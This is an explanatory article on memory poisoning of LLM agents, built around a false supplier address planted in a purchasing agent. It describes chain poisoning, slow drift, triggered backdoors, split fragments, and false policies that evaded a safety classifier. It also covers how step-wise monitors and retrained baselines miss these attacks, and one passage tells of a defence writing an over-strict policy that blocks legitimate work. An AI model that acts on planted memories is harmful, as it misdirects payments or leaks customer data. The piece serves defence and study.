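| AM-Sentry, level 2 | Saves it, as it would a false one |
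| AM-Sentry, level 3 | May reject it as a contradiction that could redirect orders |

Torres and colleagues included true changes in their simulated week, such as extended deadlines and new contact details, which makes their test more realistic than most. However, their main results average together questions about changed and unchanged facts, so a drop in performance on changed facts alone could be hard to see.

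An address can be false even if many older notes agree with it. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking high-trust entries against a database that an attacker can't alter. For the purchasing agent, that database could be the approved vendor register.

The agent could save the new address as unconfirmed and not use it in orders until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. If ten of the firm's suppliers moved in a year and an attacker planted one false address, employees would make eleven calls.

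## Poison that acts late or only in combination

An agent can store a poisoned note and go on working normally for weeks. A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory to study what such agents do before the poison takes effect. They tracked each agent's behaviour over time as well as whether the attack succeeded.

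Their article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished, names four types of attack without defining them. The names suggest roughly the following:

- **Chain poisoning** plants content that one step passes on to the next.
- **Policy rewriting** changes the rules that the agent thinks it has to follow.
- **Backdoor triggering** plants content that takes effect only when a certain cue appears.
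- **Slow drift** shifts the agent's behaviour by small amounts over many interactions.

Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could get past evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The risk didn't always rise steadily, and an agent could look suspicious at one stage and less so at the next before the attack developed.

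The article doesn't give the step at which each type became recognisable, or any detection or false alarm rates. It shows that late attacks occur in simulation, but an operator couldn't use it to decide how long to keep watching an agent.

### Why checking each step misses them

Slow drift and triggered poison escape step-by-step checks for different reasons. Suppose a monitor scores every step and raises an alarm at any score above 3. Harmless steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and slow drift raises the average to 0.5. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the monitor will flag about 22% of drifting 40-step runs and 5% of harmless ones.

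Now suppose the monitor adds up the 40 scores and compares the total with a threshold. If the operator sets this threshold to flag the same 5% of harmless runs, the monitor will catch about 94% of the drifting ones. Adding the scores helps because each step contains some evidence of drift, but too little to detect on its own. The gain would be smaller in practice because an agent's steps depend on each other. An attack that sometimes looks more normal than usual would also lower the total.

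Adding up scores doesn't help against a triggered note, because the score stays at 0 until the trigger appears. The false supplier address has no effect until someone orders bearings. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories seldom reach the context in conversations on unrelated topics.

An operator can look for such notes by supplying possible triggers. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests agents with the same triggers after different amounts of use, so that a change in their behaviour must come from the memory rather than new tasks. A firm could similarly ask a copy of its purchasing agent every week where it would send an order to each supplier, and compare the answers with last week's. This would expose the false address in March, before anyone placed an order, but it covers only the triggers that somebody thinks to test.

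The same study includes a check that runs after the agent retrieves memories and before it answers. Its recall was 97.0% and 98.4% on triggers that were not used to develop it. Its practical usefulness would also depend on how often it flags ordinary retrievals.

### When the baseline learns the poison

A monitor is especially likely to miss slow drift if the operator keeps retraining its learned baseline on recent runs. Suppose poisoned notes gradually make the purchasing agent favour one supplier, and its spending there rises by 5% a week. The monitor raises an alarm if a week's spending is more than 10% above the baseline. If the operator retrains the baseline every week on the previous week's spending, the monitor never raises an alarm, although spending more than doubles in 15 weeks. With a baseline fixed in the first week, it would raise an alarm in the third week.

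The attacker may not have to keep adding poison. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes earlier research in which agents reinforced the errors in their stored experience by following them.

Agents also change for legitimate reasons, so a baseline that is never updated can raise false alarms. LumiMAS flagged 89% of harmless runs after a developer added a weather tool. An operator could instead keep a recent baseline to catch sudden changes and an older one, built from runs that a person has checked, to catch gradual changes. The older baseline would also flag a supplier that has honestly won more business, so somebody would have to review those alarms and decide when to update that baseline.

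The danger to retrained baselines is inferred from how they work, not measured. The nearest measured case is in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies a defence that writes its own security policies after observing attacks. The defence observes a genuinely harmful run and writes a bad policy itself, without the attacker ever touching its memory. The policy still blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of availability. This attack makes the defence too strict, whereas slow drift would make it too lenient, but both rely on the defence's normal way of learning.

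### One false policy and three agents

Ahad and colleagues, whose false policy documents got past the classifier AprielGuard, call their attack semantic norm drift. In their main example, one agent fetches customer records, another summarises regulatory trends, and a third writes reports for a company's board. All three retrieve the same false policy as guidance, so one document is enough. The agents' combined work produces the violation, a prohibited customer identifier in the finished report.

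The poison was easier to spot in the agents' reasoning. For 59 of the 65 documents that the researchers counted as valid test cases, an agent cited the false policy to justify including the identifier. An investigator who can read that reasoning and knows the real rules would have a good clue to the poisoning.

The researchers also simulated 20 sessions for 56 combinations of document and model. Their measure of safety fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there. An operator who retrained a baseline on sessions 6 to 20 would be training it almost entirely on the changed behaviour. Harmless memories can also cause some drift, but Ahad and colleagues put the decline under attack at 5.6 times the natural rate.

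Researchers have proved that any log from an agent with a poisoned memory could also have come from a misaligned model with a clean memory. They conclude that auditing the model, for example by red-teaming it, cannot tell the two apart. This is right if the auditor has only the logs. But an auditor can also run the same model with an empty memory, and if the violation seen in the logs disappears, the memory is the likely cause.

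Their three defences look for evidence outside the document's wording.

**Tracking provenance.** An earlier system, FIDES, labels information by how much an agent may trust it. In 101 of 110 test pairs, the label was lost in storage, so agents retrieved the document without it in a later session. The attack succeeded in all 101. Ahad and colleagues save the label in the database with the document, which blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. That figure doesn't show how many genuine policies the labels hold back, which an operator would also need to know. The company still has to decide whose uploads may count as policy, because the attacker uses the same upload route as a compliance officer.

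**Detecting broad influence.** To affect every report, a false policy has to turn up in many different requests, so the second defence monitors how widely the agents retrieve each entry. It separated the false policies from genuine documents perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Ahad and colleagues also tried 25 ways of evading it. The variants that the agents retrieved less widely did less harm, with a correlation of 0.86, and the researchers argue that evasion must always weaken the attack.

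This argument holds only for attacks that need a wide reach. The false supplier address needs to appear in only one kind of request, so there would be no unusually wide reach to detect. But a company's real data protection policy may be relevant to almost everything the agents do.

The third defence, causal attribution, compares the agents' combined output with and without a suspect entry. If removing the entry also removes the violation, the entry probably caused it. This method identified the responsible document in 87.5% of cases with no false alarms, while a forensic method that examined only the content identified none of the responsible documents. Even if each of the 25 scenarios in the comparison supplied a harmless case, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

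### Fragments that are harmful only together

An attacker can also divide the poison among several entries. The purchasing agent might store three notes in different weeks: one that the supplier has two order desks, one that the newer desk replies faster, and one that gives the newer desk's address. None contains the claim that the supplier has moved. On Faizan's proposed scale, the last note would score 50 points instead of 90, because it contradicts nothing in memory. But an agent that retrieves all three may well send its order to the attacker.

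In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared such split attacks with direct attacks, which store a single harmful record, and triggered attacks, which store a record that takes effect only in a certain situation. They ran 1,227 cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and several small open models. The table shows how often the agent's answer matched what the attacker wanted, averaged over the models.

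| Defence | Direct | Split | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Weighting entries by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judging each entry before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Retrieval weighting, write check and anomaly filter combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

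The consistency check stopped most direct attacks, but split and triggered ones still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Weighting entries by their source made little difference to direct or triggered attacks but cut the success rate of split ones by two-thirds. This is probably because a split attack can fail if the agent misses even one fragment.

Combining the defences reduced overall attack success from 62.6% to 10.7%. Correct answers on clean tasks fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%, though this drop isn't a false alarm rate. A standard filter for improbable text left attack success at 58.6% and reduced correct answers on clean tasks to 61.3%.

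The main obstacle for split attacks was retrieval. With write-time defences in place, 38.6% of the attacks got their fragments into memory, but the software did not retrieve all the fragments for the later request. When it did retrieve them all, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 83.6% of cases. Memory systems that follow links between notes, such as Memora, might bring the fragments together more often, but Gao and colleagues did not test any.

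A judge that reads one entry at a time can easily miss entries that work as a group. Deshmukh and colleagues found that a judge based on Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 31% on entries in coordinated attacks, and one based on a smaller Mistral model had a recall of zero. MemShield's check of who wrote the entries, when and in what context caught at least 93% in both cases. An attacker who plants three notes over three weeks would leave less evidence for this check to use.

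### Finding the entry behind a bad answer

Once somebody has noticed a bad output, an investigator can remove each retrieved memory in turn, run the task again, and see whether the output changes. Gao and colleagues extend this to pairs. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes after removing each entry alone, and Δ₁₂ is the change after removing both, the interaction is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

Suppose a change counts as 1 if the agent goes back to the right address and 0 if nothing happens. If the attack needs both fragments, removing either one or both stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Gao and colleagues treat a positive value as the sign of a split attack, and measured an average of 0.18 for theirs.

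Two copies of the same false address give the opposite result. Removing either copy leaves the agent with the other, so both single changes are 0 and Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who removed one entry at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Agents in MemoryDojo often made such copies themselves when they saved records of later sessions.

Their results also suggest that triggered entries have some effect even without the trigger. Removing one changed the score by an average of 0.41 when the trigger was present and about 0.17 when it wasn't, so a test that removes memories might find some of these entries before the trigger appears.

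Such tests take a lot of computing. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing each of *K* retrieved memories requires *K* replays of the whole task, including the agent's actions. Testing five memories one at a time takes five replays, and testing every pair takes ten more.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these replays by using the model's attention weights, which control how much each token affects the model's representation of later tokens. It takes the context and the bad output, measures the attention from the output's tokens to each text in the context, and ranks the texts by that measure.

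Averaging the weights of all the tokens in a text works poorly, because only a few tokens may matter. Suppose a poisoned note has five tokens with weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and a harmless note has five tokens with a weight of 0.12 each. The harmless note has the higher average, 0.12 to 0.106. AttnTrace averages only the highest weights in each text. With the top two, the poisoned note scores 0.25 and the harmless note still scores 0.12.

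Copies of a text are a problem here too, because they split the model's attention and so each scores lower. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on random selections of the texts and averages each text's scores. Some selections contain only one of the copies, which then receives more attention.

On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, AttnTrace found injected instructions with 95% precision and 95% recall. An earlier method, TracLLM, reached 80% on both. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case and TracLLM more than 100. Wang and colleagues report that AttnTrace was also effective against 15 attacks, some of which planted false information instead of instructions, and that it withstood an attack designed to defeat it.

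AttnTrace relies on a user, a fact-checking system or another detector to identify the bad output first. It can't do this itself because every output has a highest-ranked text, even a correct one. In a clean run of the bearing order, that text would be the note with the correct address. If the agent runs on a closed model, the investigator has to measure attention in an open one such as Llama 3.1 8B, which may not rely on the same texts.

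Even a correct ranking identifies only the stored note. To trace the April order back to the web page in March, the investigator also needs a record of which session the agent wrote the note in and what it read during that session.

### What has to be removed

In the memory cycle that Yang and colleagues describe, each update builds on the previous memory, so a poisoned entry can affect everything the agent saves afterwards. An operator could restore a copy of the memory from before the poisoning, but this would also discard the useful notes saved since then.

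A more selective approach is to trace the poison forwards. The operator marks the original entry as suspect, then marks everything saved in any later session whose context included a suspect entry, and repeats this until no new entries turn up. How selective this is depends on the memory system. A-MEM supplied the poison to most later tasks in MemoryDojo's single-domain tests, so nearly every later note would be suspect. Far fewer notes would be suspect with Graphiti.

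A full clean-up would have to cover:

- the original entry, its copies, and later notes or summaries that rely on it
- all the fragments, if the attack was a split one
- the uploaded document or web page, which the agent might otherwise read and save again
- any lessons or rules that a defence learned from poisoned runs
- the poisoned runs in the monitor's training data, followed by retraining

Other memories may need checking too. Habler of Cisco told Help Net Security that a poisoned entry can spread to another user's conversation or to a background subagent. He recommends giving memories expiry dates, which would limit how long an undiscovered entry could do harm. This works only if each copy keeps the original's expiry date instead of getting a new one.

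The operator should then repeat the request that led to the alarm, with the trigger present if there was one. When Gao and colleagues removed the poison from retrieval, 95.7% of the bad answers from direct attacks became clean, as did 92.2% of those from triggered attacks and 88.9% of those from split attacks. The rest stayed bad, even though the researchers knew exactly which entries to remove.
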